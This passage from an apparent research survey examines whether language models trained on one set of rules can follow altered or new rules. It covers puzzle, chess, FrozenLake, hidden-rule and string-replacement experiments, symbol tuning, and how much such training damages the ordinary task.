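| Role names | Knights and knaves become saints and sinners | Yes, with the new words |
| Swapped roles | Knights lie and knaves tell the truth | No, everyone's label is reversed |

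Only the last change alters the rule. The others test whether a model can solve a different or reworded puzzle under the rule it was trained on.

The paper's memorization score is the share of puzzles that a model solves in their original form but not after a change:

$$\text{memorization score}=\frac{\text{solved originally}-\text{solved both times}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

A model that solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, and still solves 40 of those 90 after the change, scores 0.5. The fine-tuned models scored around that level on eight-person training puzzles. Changing what people claimed hurt performance more than changing names or order. We would expect this if the models partly recalled answers, because a recalled answer is still right when only the order changes.

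Swapping the roles reduced accuracy the most, to nearly zero, and Llama3-8B's memorization score was about 80%. With three people, a random guess is right one time in eight, so accuracy near zero suggests that the models consistently used the old meanings.

Calling this failure "memorization" is misleading, because a model could reason perfectly from the old meanings and still never solve a swapped puzzle. Under those meanings, the correct answer contradicts every statement in the puzzle. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models were biased towards seeing knights as good characters. Another possible cause is the frozen prompt, since every training puzzle said that knights tell the truth. Lin and colleagues blame such prompts for similar failures in cards and Sokoban. Training with invented role names and then swapping them would help separate the two explanations.

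On ordinary puzzles, memorization and reasoning both increased during training. The memorization score, which is the share of all puzzles that a model solves but then fails when they are changed, went up. The failure rate on changed versions of solved puzzles went down. Both can happen because the model solves more puzzles overall. For example, a model might first solve 20 of 100 puzzles and fail 15 of those when they are changed, then later solve 90 and fail 45. Its memorization score would rise from 0.15 to 0.45, while its failure rate would fall from 75% to 50%.

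The models also improved on puzzles with more or fewer people than they had trained on. After training on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, without worked steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none, and about 90% of those with four or five people. So a model can learn to solve new puzzles of different sizes under one rule, but this evidently doesn't guarantee that it will follow a new definition of a knight.

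These results are now mainly of historical interest. Apart from OpenAI's o1, no model that Xie and colleagues tested without fine-tuning solved more than 70% of even the two-person puzzles. *Logic-RL* (2025) compared RL on the same kind of puzzle with SFT on correct solutions sampled from a model. RL reached higher accuracy on new puzzles with little or no rise in the memorization score. But the paper measured memorization by changing statements and their order and didn't swap the roles, so the result doesn't show whether RL helps with a changed rule. A fair comparison would also have to match the number of solutions per puzzle, given what Hou and colleagues found about unequal data.

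### Legal moves and good moves in chess

A chess player can know how every piece moves and still play badly, so legality and strength need separate tests. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer from scratch on about 525 million positions from ordinary online games. It was trained to predict the move chosen by Stockfish, a leading chess program, in each position. The model's only input is a text description of the current position. It is not given the rules, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal move.

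The researchers removed training positions that can arise only after a pawn is promoted, such as those with three white queens or two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. For tests, they used positions of this kind and starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. They also built extreme boards with up to 15 white knights. The table gives percentages.

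| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Other positions with too many pieces of one kind | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Other positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Boards with many knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

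The model clearly learned how the pieces move, and this learning carries over to unfamiliar boards. All four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved pinned pieces, which can't move because that would expose their own king. The second column is harder to interpret because an opening has several good moves, where a puzzle generally has one, so a move that differs from Stockfish's isn't necessarily a mistake.

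The Chess960 starting positions are a weaker test of legality than whole games, because a model that always moved the king's pawn forward two squares would make a legal move in every one of them. Mészáros and colleagues had the model play whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish and against people and programs on the website Lichess.

| Game | Legal moves in the tournament | Place among six players | Lichess rating | Share of Lichess players it outranked |
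|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.9% | 3rd | 1550 | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 5th | 1571 | 42.9% |
| Horde | 96.0% | 6th | 1178 | 8.4% |

Small differences in the rate of illegal moves add up over a game. If errors were independent, the model would play 40 moves without an illegal one about 77% of the time in Chess960 but 19% of the time in Horde.

The model's playing strength fell more than its ability to make legal moves. Measured against the same versions of Stockfish, it was about 240 rating points weaker in Chess960 than in standard chess. Its Lichess ratings in the two games were almost the same, which Mészáros and colleagues suggest may be because its human opponents also rely on memorized openings. Stockfish is a steadier comparison because it searches for a good move in either game.

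Horde changes the goal as well as the starting position. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The model won 31 of its 250 tournament games as White. The paper's text reports 76 wins as Black, but its results table implies 45, and 76 is the total for both colours. Mészáros and colleagues think the model adapted somewhat, because it did better as Black, when it has to capture pawns instead of giving checkmate. But the model could have won those games without adapting to the new goal, because capturing undefended pieces is also a good habit in ordinary chess and Black has a slight advantage in Horde.

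None of these tests changes how a piece moves, so they show that the model can apply the default rules to new boards, but not that it can follow different rules. The model also can't be given a new rule, because its input contains only the position. A model that accepts rules as input might still fail, as GPT-4 often did in 2023 when it had to judge openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

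### Fifteen rules for a frozen lake

In FrozenLake, a player crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Hao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation to Rules*, fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on 15 altered versions of the game, with 20,000 examples of each. In one version the player has two lives, and in another, stepping into a hole swaps the start and the goal. The model is given a picture of the grid, a description of the rules and a list of moves, and predicts what happens at each step.

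Hao and colleagues then tested the model on five new rules, with 100 problems for each. The table compares these with the most similar trained rules.

| New rule for stepping into a hole | Most similar trained rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The ice is wet, so the player moves two steps forward | A rocket moves the player two steps forward | 94.2% |
| The player teleports to row 2, column 2 | The player teleports to the start | 99.0% |
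| The player must repeat an action three times for it to work | The player must repeat every later action three times | 76.1% |
| A rocket moves the player three steps forward | A rocket moves the player two steps forward | 59.2% |
| The player freezes and the next action is skipped | None, according to the paper | 71.1% for the explanation, 0% for the result |

The first rule differs from a trained rule only in its wording, since the player makes the same moves. The second rule changes the destination, and the model scored almost perfectly on it. Both scores are about as high as we could expect, because a similar model trained on the ordinary game predicted outcomes correctly about 96% of the time.

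The third rule is also close to a trained one, since the model had already been trained to repeat actions three times. Accuracy was still only 76.1%, possibly because the model confused this rule with two other trained rules that require just two repetitions.

The fourth rule is a better test of transfer because it changes a number, much as moving from base 9 to base 8 does. The model had to replace a two with a three, and accuracy fell to 59.2%. If many of the wrong answers moved the player two steps, that would show the model was falling back on the trained rule, but Hao and colleagues don't break the errors down this way. They also don't report matching scores from before fine-tuning for their five results, so we can't calculate a transfer ratio.

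Under the freezing rule, the model usually explained correctly that the next action should be skipped, then carried it out anyway. The earlier base 7 and shift cipher examples showed the same gap between describing a rule and applying it.

The freezing rule may be less new than the paper suggests. Under one rule used in training, the player must repeat an action twice, so the first action after stepping into a hole also has no effect. If the player then moves right twice, both rules leave the player one square to the right. A score of zero is surprising given this overlap. It may partly reflect the scoring method, which required the model's output to match the expected text exactly.

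### When the player writes the rules

In Baba Is You, the player can change the rules by pushing word blocks around a grid. Words that line up form a rule for as long as they stay in place. If the player pushes three blocks together to form FLAG IS WIN, touching a flag wins the level. Pushing a word out of WALL IS STOP lets the player walk through walls. The solver therefore has to plan with rules that don't exist yet, which none of the earlier tasks requires.

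In *Baba is LLM*, van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B for the game Baba Is You. The training data contained 10,500 general logic questions, 289 questions about how the game works, and only 15 solved levels. The researchers graded each model's reasoning by hand on 14 fairly easy levels. Mistral became better at identifying objects and word blocks, and OLMo became better at describing what stood in the way of a solution, but neither clearly improved at solving the levels.

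The training set had only 15 solved levels, so little can be concluded from this result about what more training could achieve. The mistakes are more informative. Some levels contained the rule FLAG IS WIN but no flag, so the player had to turn another object into one. Most of the models tested inferred from the rule that a flag was already there. GPT-4o, which did best without fine-tuning, proposed breaking rules whose blocks it couldn't move. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

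### Learning to discover hidden rules

In *WITNESS*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL can teach a model to deal with rules it isn't told. They built games in the style of *The Witness*, a 2016 puzzle video game. The player draws a path across a grid, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. One rule might require the path to pass through every marked dot, for example. When the game rejects a path, it highlights the cells that broke a rule. The model sees the board as text and can keep notes on its hypotheses from one level to the next.

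The researchers separated the games by rule:

- The 22 training games include 8 with one basic rule each from *The Witness* and 14 with newly generated rules.
- Of the 8 validation games, 4 combine the trained basic rules in new ways and 4 use basic rules that are absent from training.
- The 17 private test games have 20 levels each and use generated rules that are absent from training.

An automated check compared each generated rule with the earlier ones to screen out duplicates. This separated training and test rules more strictly than in FrozenLake, where one test rule was a trained rule in different words.

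The main score covers the first five levels of a game and depends on how many actions the model takes. If people needed $h_\ell$ actions on average to solve level $\ell$, and the model needed $m_\ell$, then

$$s_\ell=\min\left(\left(\frac{h_\ell}{m_\ell}\right)^2,\,1.15\right),\qquad \text{score}=100\cdot\frac{s_1+2s_2+3s_3+4s_4+5s_5}{15}.$$

An unsolved level scores zero, and a further cap stops fast play on one level from offsetting failure on another. A model that matches people on the first level and then fails the second scores 6.7.

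Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO, mainly rewarding it for each level it solved. On the private test games, its score rose from 2.1 to 5.4. Over five runs of each game, it solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67, which raised the average from 0.8 to 1.4 levels per run. The training did transfer to held-out rules, but a run ends at the first level the model fails, and the trained model still typically failed on the first or second.

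Part of this gain may come from thinking more before acting. The researchers trained and tested the model with its extended reasoning mode off, so it had to reason in a short written analysis. With that mode on, the model scored 6.4 and solved 112 levels without this training. The settings differ in other ways too, but RL may partly have taught the model to use the written analysis for reasoning it could already do.

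A second experiment gives a better idea of what the model learned. Ning and colleagues wrote out the true rules of the validation games and added them to the prompt. As a control, they added general advice of about the same length. The table gives the scores for each condition.

| Model | Rules hidden | General advice | Rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before RL | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
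| Qwen3.8-27B after 10 rounds of RL | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |

Stating the rules hardly helped Qwen before RL, but after RL it raised the score by 32 points, and the model completed all five levels in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 6 before training. The training games never stated their rules, so the model had not practised reading them. RL seems to have made the model much better at planning a path that obeys a known rule, but discovering the rule remained difficult.

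This is some of the best evidence that training on one group of rules can help a model follow others, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Half of the validation games reuse basic rules from training, and the scores in this experiment don't separate them from the rest. The researchers also used the validation games to choose among saved versions of the model, which may have raised the trained model's scores. But when the rules were stated, 57% of the trained model's responses contained no plan, because it tended to run out of space while reasoning. The game then made a random move, so the model might have scored higher with more space.

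Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra solved every level once they knew the rules. For the strongest models, the main difficulty in these games is now discovering an unfamiliar rule rather than following it once it is stated. On the private test games, the best of 18 models, Claude Fable 5, solved only 24% of the levels. These models had to work without running code. Opus 5's score on the private games rose from 31 to 68 with a system that let it run code, although programs did much of the searching for valid paths.

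The smaller Qwen3.5-9B did not improve under the same training. Its reward stayed flat even on the training games, so this was not a failure to transfer.

Ning and colleagues also tested whether the training helped outside grid puzzles, this time with extended reasoning switched on. Qwen3.8-27B improved by an average of 4.1 points across four benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 6.2. Its accuracy on the invented ciphers in CipherBank rose from 73.8% to 78.6%, and its score on a test of choosing experiments to rule out hypotheses rose from 86.3% to 88.6%. The evidence was weaker for the other two benchmarks, on discovering physical laws and on seeking evidence against one's own hypothesis, because their confidence intervals reached or included zero.

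The cipher result is the closest to the altered-rule tasks in earlier sections, because the model trained only on paths through grids but improved at working out unfamiliar codes. A second copy, trained with a different method of assigning credit to individual steps, gained 4.3 points on the ciphers and 2.7 on average across the four benchmarks. This similar result makes it less likely that the improvement was due to chance in one training run.

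## How many rules must a model train on before it can follow new ones?

The number depends on the model and the task. Small models trained from scratch start to follow new rules suddenly, after training on between 250 and 1,000 rules. Pretrained models sometimes need fewer, but researchers have measured this less carefully, and the result depends on how much the new rules differ from the training rules. The FrozenLake and *WITNESS* experiments each used one set of training rules, so they can't show the effect of adding more.

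### Why variety should help

If every training prompt specifies base 9, a model can ignore the base and still answer correctly. If we add sums in base 8, a model that ignores the base will get some answers wrong. But the model still doesn't have to learn how bases work. It can treat "base 8" and "base 9" as labels for two memorised methods, and it will then have no method for base 7. Each extra base adds another method to memorise, while a general procedure that takes the base from the prompt stays the same size. At some point, the general procedure should become easier to learn than all the separate methods. The same argument applies to unstated rules, except that the model has to infer the rule from examples instead of reading it.

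Training on a few rules may be enough to get a model to stop ignoring the prompt, which is roughly what Lin and colleagues found when they varied the card values. Following a new rule well is harder than this first step.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) makes this argument mathematically. When the training tasks vary, a model first learns what they have in common and then learns their differences much faster. The analysis also shows that a model can succeed on tasks that could not have appeared in training, and experiments with GPT-2 gave consistent results.

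### A million string replacements

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, separated the number of rules from the amount of training. Each prompt contains a word and a rule that replaces only the first occurrence of one string of letters with another. For example, the rule iss → art changes "mississippi" to "martissippi", and the rule iss → ill changes it to "millissippi".

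The researchers trained small transformers from scratch, each on a million examples, and varied only the number of rules those examples covered. A model saw each rule 10,000 times when there were 100 rules, but only 10 times when there were 100,000. They then tested each model on 100,000 examples of new rules.

Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, no matter how many examples of each rule they saw, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did. Most of the change happened at around 400 rules.

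In a second version, some strings didn't contain the letters to be replaced, and the model had to return them unchanged. Models trained on few rules returned every string unchanged when the rule was new. If half the test strings need no change, such a model scores 50% without applying any new rule, so a tester should score the two kinds of string separately.

The threshold also depends on how varied the strings are. In another test, the letters to be replaced occurred between 1 and 20 times in each string. The table shows percentage accuracy on this test for models trained on different numbers of occurrences.

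| Occurrences in each training string | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 71 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 88 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 84 |
| 20 | 0 | 7 | 28 | 73 |
| A mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 0 | 62 | 94 | 94 |

With 500 rules, models failed almost completely unless the strings were varied, in which case they scored 62%. With 1,000 rules, which had been enough in the first experiment, models trained on one kind of string scored between 28% and 71%.

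The training rules also need to vary in pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained some models only on rules with regular patterns: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), a repeated block (abcabc) or a block followed by its mirror image (abccba). A model trained on one pattern could apply new rules with the same pattern, but scored zero on rules with a looser pattern or none, even after training on thousands of rules. Combining repeated letters with repeated blocks didn't help. Training on all three patterns did, as long as there were more than 500 rules.

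Rules that rarely appear in training do little to help a model follow new ones. When the researchers drew most of the examples from a few of 1,000 rules, accuracy on new rules fell sharply, because the model was in effect training on fewer than 500. With 10,000 rules or more, an uneven mixture did little harm.

### Inferring a rule from examples

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, studied unstated rules of the form

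$$z = ax + by \bmod p,$$

where "mod $p$" means the remainder after dividing by $p$. They mostly used $p = 29$. Each pair $(a,b)$ is a separate task, so there are $29^2 = 841$ tasks. With $a=2$ and $b=3$, the inputs $x=10$ and $y=5$ give 35, which leaves a remainder of 6.

The model gets a list of up to 32 examples, such as (10, 5, 6) and (1, 4, 14), and has to predict the third number in each without being given $a$ or $b$. These two examples are enough to work out that $a=2$ and $b=3$. The researchers trained small transformers on some $(a, b)$ pairs and tested them on others. They also held out some inputs $x$ and $y$, which let them distinguish four outcomes.

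| Outcome | New inputs, trained pairs | Familiar inputs, new pairs | New inputs, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises the training data | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Learns the trained tasks | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Handles new tasks, but only on familiar inputs | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Learns the general method | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

With few training pairs $(a, b)$, the model could solve a problem by finding which memorised pair fitted the examples, but this fails when the right pair wasn't in the training data. From about 256 training pairs, a six-layer model could solve new tasks. He et al. think the model could no longer store every pair and had to find a way to calculate $a$ and $b$ from the examples. As accuracy on new tasks rose, accuracy on the training data fell, which is consistent with a change of method.

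But with 256 pairs, the six-layer model's performance on new tasks first improved and then declined as training continued. The researchers attribute this to competition between two mechanisms, one that memorises and one that generalises. A six-layer model can eventually memorise 256 pairs, and it can then do well in training without the general method. A four-layer model balanced the two mechanisms better, while a two-layer model couldn't solve new tasks with 256 pairs. With 512 pairs, the general method dominated even in the six-layer model.

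Jin and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they fine-tuned Llama on cards, but they trained it on only one rule, so the cause may be different.

The 256 pairs are 30% of all the tasks, and 512 are 61%. In string replacement, 1,000 rules are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The two thresholds are similar as counts but very different as shares of the total, so neither gives a general formula.

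The training set-up helped too. He and colleagues chose pairs in groups of four that form rectangles on the grid of possible values, and represented each task equally in every training batch. When they drew the batches at random, the model couldn't learn any of the tasks. A model trained on less orderly data might need many more rules, or fail altogether.

### Do pretrained models have a threshold?

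The models in these experiments were trained from scratch. A pretrained model may need fewer rules, because its training data already included many examples of rules being stated and applied. However, fine-tuning must also override its default behavior, which could raise the number.

Zhang and colleagues tried Llama-2-7B on a harder task, since a pretrained model can already replace strings. The model had to replace a word in a sentence and encrypt the new word with a Caesar cipher, using a shift given in the prompt. To replace "cat" with "dog" at a shift of 3, it should write "grj". In 40% of the 40,000 training examples, the sentence didn't contain the word to be replaced, and the model had to copy the sentence. After training on a small number of instructions, Llama could only copy sentences. With more instructions, it learned to replace and encrypt words that it hadn't seen in training.

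This probably isn't transfer between cipher shifts. The researchers picked the shift at random in both training and testing, and only 25 shifts change the text, so the model must have practised nearly all of them before it was tested on new words.

In *Only-IF* (2024), an expanded version of the paper, the same researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B to apply rules of algebra. The rule $a^2-b^2=(a+b)(a-b)$, for example, turns $(2x+5)^2-(3y-6)^2$ into

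$$(2x+5+3y-6)\,(2x+5-(3y-6)).$$

The model has to recognize that $2x+5$ corresponds to $a$, often inside a longer expression. With the total fixed at 50,000 examples, accuracy on new rules rose with the number of training rules, even though the model saw fewer examples of each. Pretraining text surely contains many of these rules, but the model was poor at applying them before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning probably made it better at fitting a stated rule to an expression.

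Variety also helps in RL. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments, each a program that generates problems of one type, such as sorting numbers or solving Sudoku puzzles, and checks the answers. They trained four language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, using the same training set-up each time, and tested them on 50 others. Each increase in the number of training environments improved all four models' accuracy on the held-out ones.

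One environment can generate unlimited problems, so a lack of data doesn't explain why the models trained on a single environment did worse. But four collection sizes are too few to show whether there is a sudden threshold. The researchers also used only one collection of each size, so part of the gap between training on 1 environment and training on 4 may depend on which environments they picked. Going from sorting to Sudoku is also a much bigger change than going from base 9 to base 8.

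*Forge* (2026) reports a much smaller effect. After RL on 10 types of optimisation problem, a model scored 53.6 on tests of other skills, compared with 53.0 after training on three types with over three times as much data per type. The 0.6-point difference could easily be noise, although the paper calls it striking. A safer conclusion is that spreading the data over more tasks did no harm.

### Training on arbitrary labels

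Some experiments give the model a new rule in nearly every prompt. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) did this with text classification, such as labelling film reviews "positive" or "negative". They replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as "foo" and "bar", and removed the instructions. The model could work out what "foo" meant only from the worked examples in the prompt.

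"Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models" reports fine-tuning versions of Google's Flan-PaLM on 22 data sets, with labels drawn from about 30,000 symbols. Memorising what each symbol means is useless, because "foo" might stand for praise in one prompt and something unrelated in the next.

One test of symbol tuning swapped the usual labels in the prompt's examples, marking good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive". The models had never trained on this altered rule. Before symbol tuning, they scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, because they kept using the labels' usual meanings. Symbol tuning raised accuracy by 26.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 in the 62-billion one and 34.0 in the 540-billion one.

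These large gains only brought the average up to about the level of guessing. A model can reach 50% by giving up the labels' old meanings without adopting the new ones. On a few data sets, the tuned models scored well above 50%, so they had learned to follow swapped labels in at least some cases. Before instruction tuning (fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions), the models could already do this to some extent, so symbol tuning may partly have restored an ability that instruction tuning had weakened.

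Symbol tuning also helped models infer simple operations from examples, such as removing the last item of a list or swapping the 0s and 1s in a string. Although the fine-tuning data contained no similar tasks, accuracy on the list tasks rose by 18.2 points in the smallest model and 3.6 in the largest. The models apparently learned to rely more on the examples in the prompt, whatever rule those examples followed.

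Studies disagree about how well small models follow swapped labels without such training. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks and reports that none ever overrode the labels' usual meanings after a few examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested could learn swapped labels from examples, including two with just over a billion parameters. The two results may measure different things. On a task with two labels, any answer that is wrong under the usual meanings is right under the swapped ones, so Krishna Kumar's rate of exactly zero suggests a stricter measure than plain accuracy.

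Fine-tuning directly on swapped labels works better than showing examples in the prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the task of deciding whether a list of movements leads back to the starting point, with the answers "yes" and "no" swapped. Gemma-2 27B performed very poorly when it only saw examples in the prompt. It did much better after fine-tuning, especially when each training prompt also contained worked examples. Adding a sentence to explain that the answers were swapped helped further.

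The researchers trained and tested the model on the same swap, so the experiment doesn't show transfer to a new rule. An easy way to test for transfer would be to train a model on swapped answers in one task and see whether it follows them in another.

### Practising with written rules

Another approach is to train a model on many tasks, with the rule written out each time. It grew out of rule-following fine-tuning, which *Case-Based or Rule-Based* used to make GPT-3.5 quote each line of a program as it applied that line. The original method needed new training for every task.

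Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers*, extended it to many tasks. They collected 88, mostly programming exercises that repeat a simple step, such as adding up the digits of a number until only one digit is left. Training had two stages:

1. The model practised 76 of the tasks, with 300 examples of each at every length from 1 to 15. For a task on numbers, the length is the number of digits.
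2. It then had a short round of fine-tuning on one of the 12 remaining tasks, with 5,000 examples of length 1 to 5. The researchers tested it on lengths 6 to 30.

Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy more slowly on long problems than a copy that had gone through only the second stage. The 32-billion-parameter version lost very little, even at length 30. The published version of the paper, *Beyond Single-Task* (2025), uses 86 tasks. In it, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 95% on 30-digit addition after training on sums of one to five digits, while DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored 72%.

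A common error in these tasks is to repeat a step too many or too few times. Models that had been through the first stage were much better at getting the count right, and Hu and colleagues think this skill carried over from one task to another. The first stage still helped with longer inputs on the one task where they replaced the Python program with a description in English.

Some of the advantage may come from training on longer problems rather than on many rules. The first stage added about 310,000 training examples, with lengths of up to 15, while the other models trained on nothing longer than 5. A fairer control would train another model on the same number of examples, with the same lengths, from only one or two tasks.

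The second stage also means the model trains on the "new" rule before the test. Hu and colleagues avoided this in a separate experiment by replacing the second stage with one worked example in the prompt. For that experiment, they added 100,000 training examples, each with its own rule built from 22 short pieces of code. The trained model did much better than the original on the new programming exercises. This is more direct evidence of transfer to a new stated rule, and it came from training on a very large number of rules.

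Even here, the rules weren't altered. The program in the prompt describes decimal addition, the default task, so it matches what the model had already learned. A model that follows such programs well might still write a decimal answer when given a base-9 program, which conflicts with what it learned.

### What counts as a new rule?

A new test rule might change a number in a training rule, combine familiar parts in a new way, or require an idea that never appeared in training. Training on the same number of rules can give very different results in these three cases.

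Changing only a number in a rule can still cause trouble, as it did in FrozenLake when the player had to move three steps instead of two. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, using instructions about the form of an answer, such as a limit on the number of sentences. They trained a model with limits between 20 and 40 and tested it with limits between 1 and 20. It did consistently worse than a model trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as the model trained on the test range, and often better.

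The training range may have made this example harder than it looks. Most answers have fewer than 20 sentences, so a model can usually obey a limit of 30 without reading it, but not a limit of 5. The higher limits therefore gave the model little reason to pay attention to the number, as with a frozen prompt. For number bases, this suggests checking that the training problems have different answers in different bases.

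The same researchers also tested 58 new types of instruction, such as writing two statements for every question. After RL on other instructions, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 25.5% to 44.6% on the new types. On a standard test whose instruction types it had practised, it improved from 81.1% to 92.2%. The transfer ratio is 1.7, but it is this high mainly because the model had little room to improve on the practised types. Pyatkin and colleagues had also designed some of the training instructions to teach skills that many of the new types need, such as counting and copying.

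They then left whole categories of instruction out of training. Leaving out instructions about length or required keywords lowered the score on the standard test the most. Leaving out those about capital letters or format made little difference, but the model already scored 83% and 94% on these before training, so it may not have needed any transfer to do well on them.

New combinations of familiar parts seem to be easier. In He and colleagues' experiment, 256 training pairs include each value of $a$ about nine times on average, with different values of $b$, so the model rarely had to handle a value it had not seen in training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports a similar result for pretrained models on Countdown, a puzzle like the 24 game but with a varying target. After RL on data with a random half of the solution patterns removed, a 3-billion-parameter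 model still used 99% of all the patterns and averaged 69% accuracy on puzzles with four numbers. The models could probably write many of these expressions before RL, so RL may have made them more reliable instead of teaching them to combine operations.

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, compared new combinations of familiar ideas with new ideas. In their task, the learner sees objects of different shapes, colours and sizes and has to work out what a made-up word means. For example, "wudsy" might mean "blue or small, but not both". The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 7B on 92 of 112 such rules and tested it on the other 20. They trained it to match how often people gave each answer, including wrong ones, and measured how closely its answers matched people's rather than its accuracy.

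On the 20 held-out rules, the model matched people about as well as a copy trained on all 112, and much better than before fine-tuning. Loo and colleagues suggest that it could do this because the held-out rules shared parts with the trained ones. Their example is a model trained on "not (circle xor blue)" and then tested on "circle xor (not blue)", where "xor" means one or the other but not both. These two rules are logically the same, since both pick out the blue circles and the objects that are neither blue nor circles. The model is given only objects and labels, not the wording of the rule, so the held-out rule in this example isn't new to it. The result for the other held-out rules would be easier to interpret if the researchers had first removed such duplicates.

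Fine-tuning barely changed the model's behaviour, however, on rules that needed a new idea. In these rules, the word referred to objects with the most common colour in the set (the majority rule) or the least common (the minority rule). None of the 112 training rules involved majorities or minorities. After training that included the minority rule, the model still explained only 22% of the variation in people's answers on the majority rule, up from 0%.

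The researchers tested only two rules of this kind, with one list of objects for each, so the evidence is thin. Still, the results are evidence against explaining the earlier success by saying that fine-tuning mainly taught the model how people tend to answer in this task. If it had, the model's answers should have become more like people's on the majority and minority rules as well. Loo and colleagues think it more likely that fine-tuning made the model rely more on logical concepts it already had. The model had done well on many of the rules before any training, and after training it was still guessing on some rules that people can learn.

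## Does training on altered rules damage the ordinary task?

Training on altered rules can damage the ordinary task, and the damage probably depends most on whether the prompt states the rule. Few researchers have measured accuracy on the ordinary task after this training, so much of the evidence comes from studies of other kinds of fine-tuning.

### One sum with two correct answers

The sum 4+6 is 10 in base 10 and 12 in base 8. Suppose we fine-tune a model on base 8, and every prompt states the base: "In base 8, what is 4+6?" The model can learn to answer 12 to this prompt and still answer 10 to the ordinary question, because the two prompts differ.

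Now suppose the training prompt is only "4+6=" and the target is still 12. The model has to give a new answer to an old input $x$. Its probabilities for all possible answers add up to 1, so

$$\pi(10\mid x)\le 1-\pi(12\mid x).$$

If the model has learned to give the altered answer, 12, with 99% probability, it can give the ordinary answer, 10, at most 1% of the time. The training data require this loss, so it isn't a side effect. If we use the same prompts to measure how often the model still gives the ordinary answer, a perfectly trained model will score close to zero.

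Stating the rule in the prompt makes it possible for a model to learn the altered answer and keep the ordinary one, but doesn't guarantee it. If every training prompt specifies base 8, the model may start using base 8 for ordinary sums too, writing ten as 12. The same weights also process both base-8 and ordinary prompts, so training on one kind can change the answers to the other.

### Few studies measured the ordinary task

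Chen and colleagues mention impaired everyday conversation after training on false arithmetic, but that isn't a measurement of ordinary addition.

In the Sokoban experiment by Lin and colleagues, Qwen and Llama each solved 91% of the puzzles with the ordinary move names after training on renamed moves. Copies trained on the ordinary names solved 98% for Qwen and 92% for Llama. When the training data also contained written reasoning, Qwen scored 100% and Llama 99%, whether or not the moves were renamed in training.

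Training with stated, altered names therefore did little harm to performance on puzzles with the ordinary names. But the models could rarely solve these puzzles before training, so the experiment shows that they learned the ordinary task from altered versions of it. It doesn't show whether such training would damage a skill they already had. Lin and colleagues didn't test the models' general abilities.

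If face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13 by default, Jin and colleagues' card results partly measure how well the model retains the default rule. During supervised training with face cards worth 10, Qwen's accuracy under that rule rose from 20% at checkpoint 100 to 68% at checkpoint 1600, while its accuracy with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 fell from 20% to 13%.

Between the checkpoint with the best held-out accuracy and the end of SFT, the average score on five general benchmarks fell from 55.6% to 45.4% for Llama and from 70.2% to 67.2% for Qwen. RL then raised the averages to 51.4% and 68.6%. The individual benchmark scores are all whole numbers, which suggests roughly 100 questions per benchmark, so the changes on single benchmarks are uncertain. The comparison starts partway through SFT, so it doesn't show how much the models had already lost.

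### Measuring how far a model has moved

One influential account links forgetting to how far a model's outputs drift during training. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt $x$, an original model $\pi_0$ and a trained model $\pi$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. It becomes large when the trained model rarely gives answers that the original gave often.

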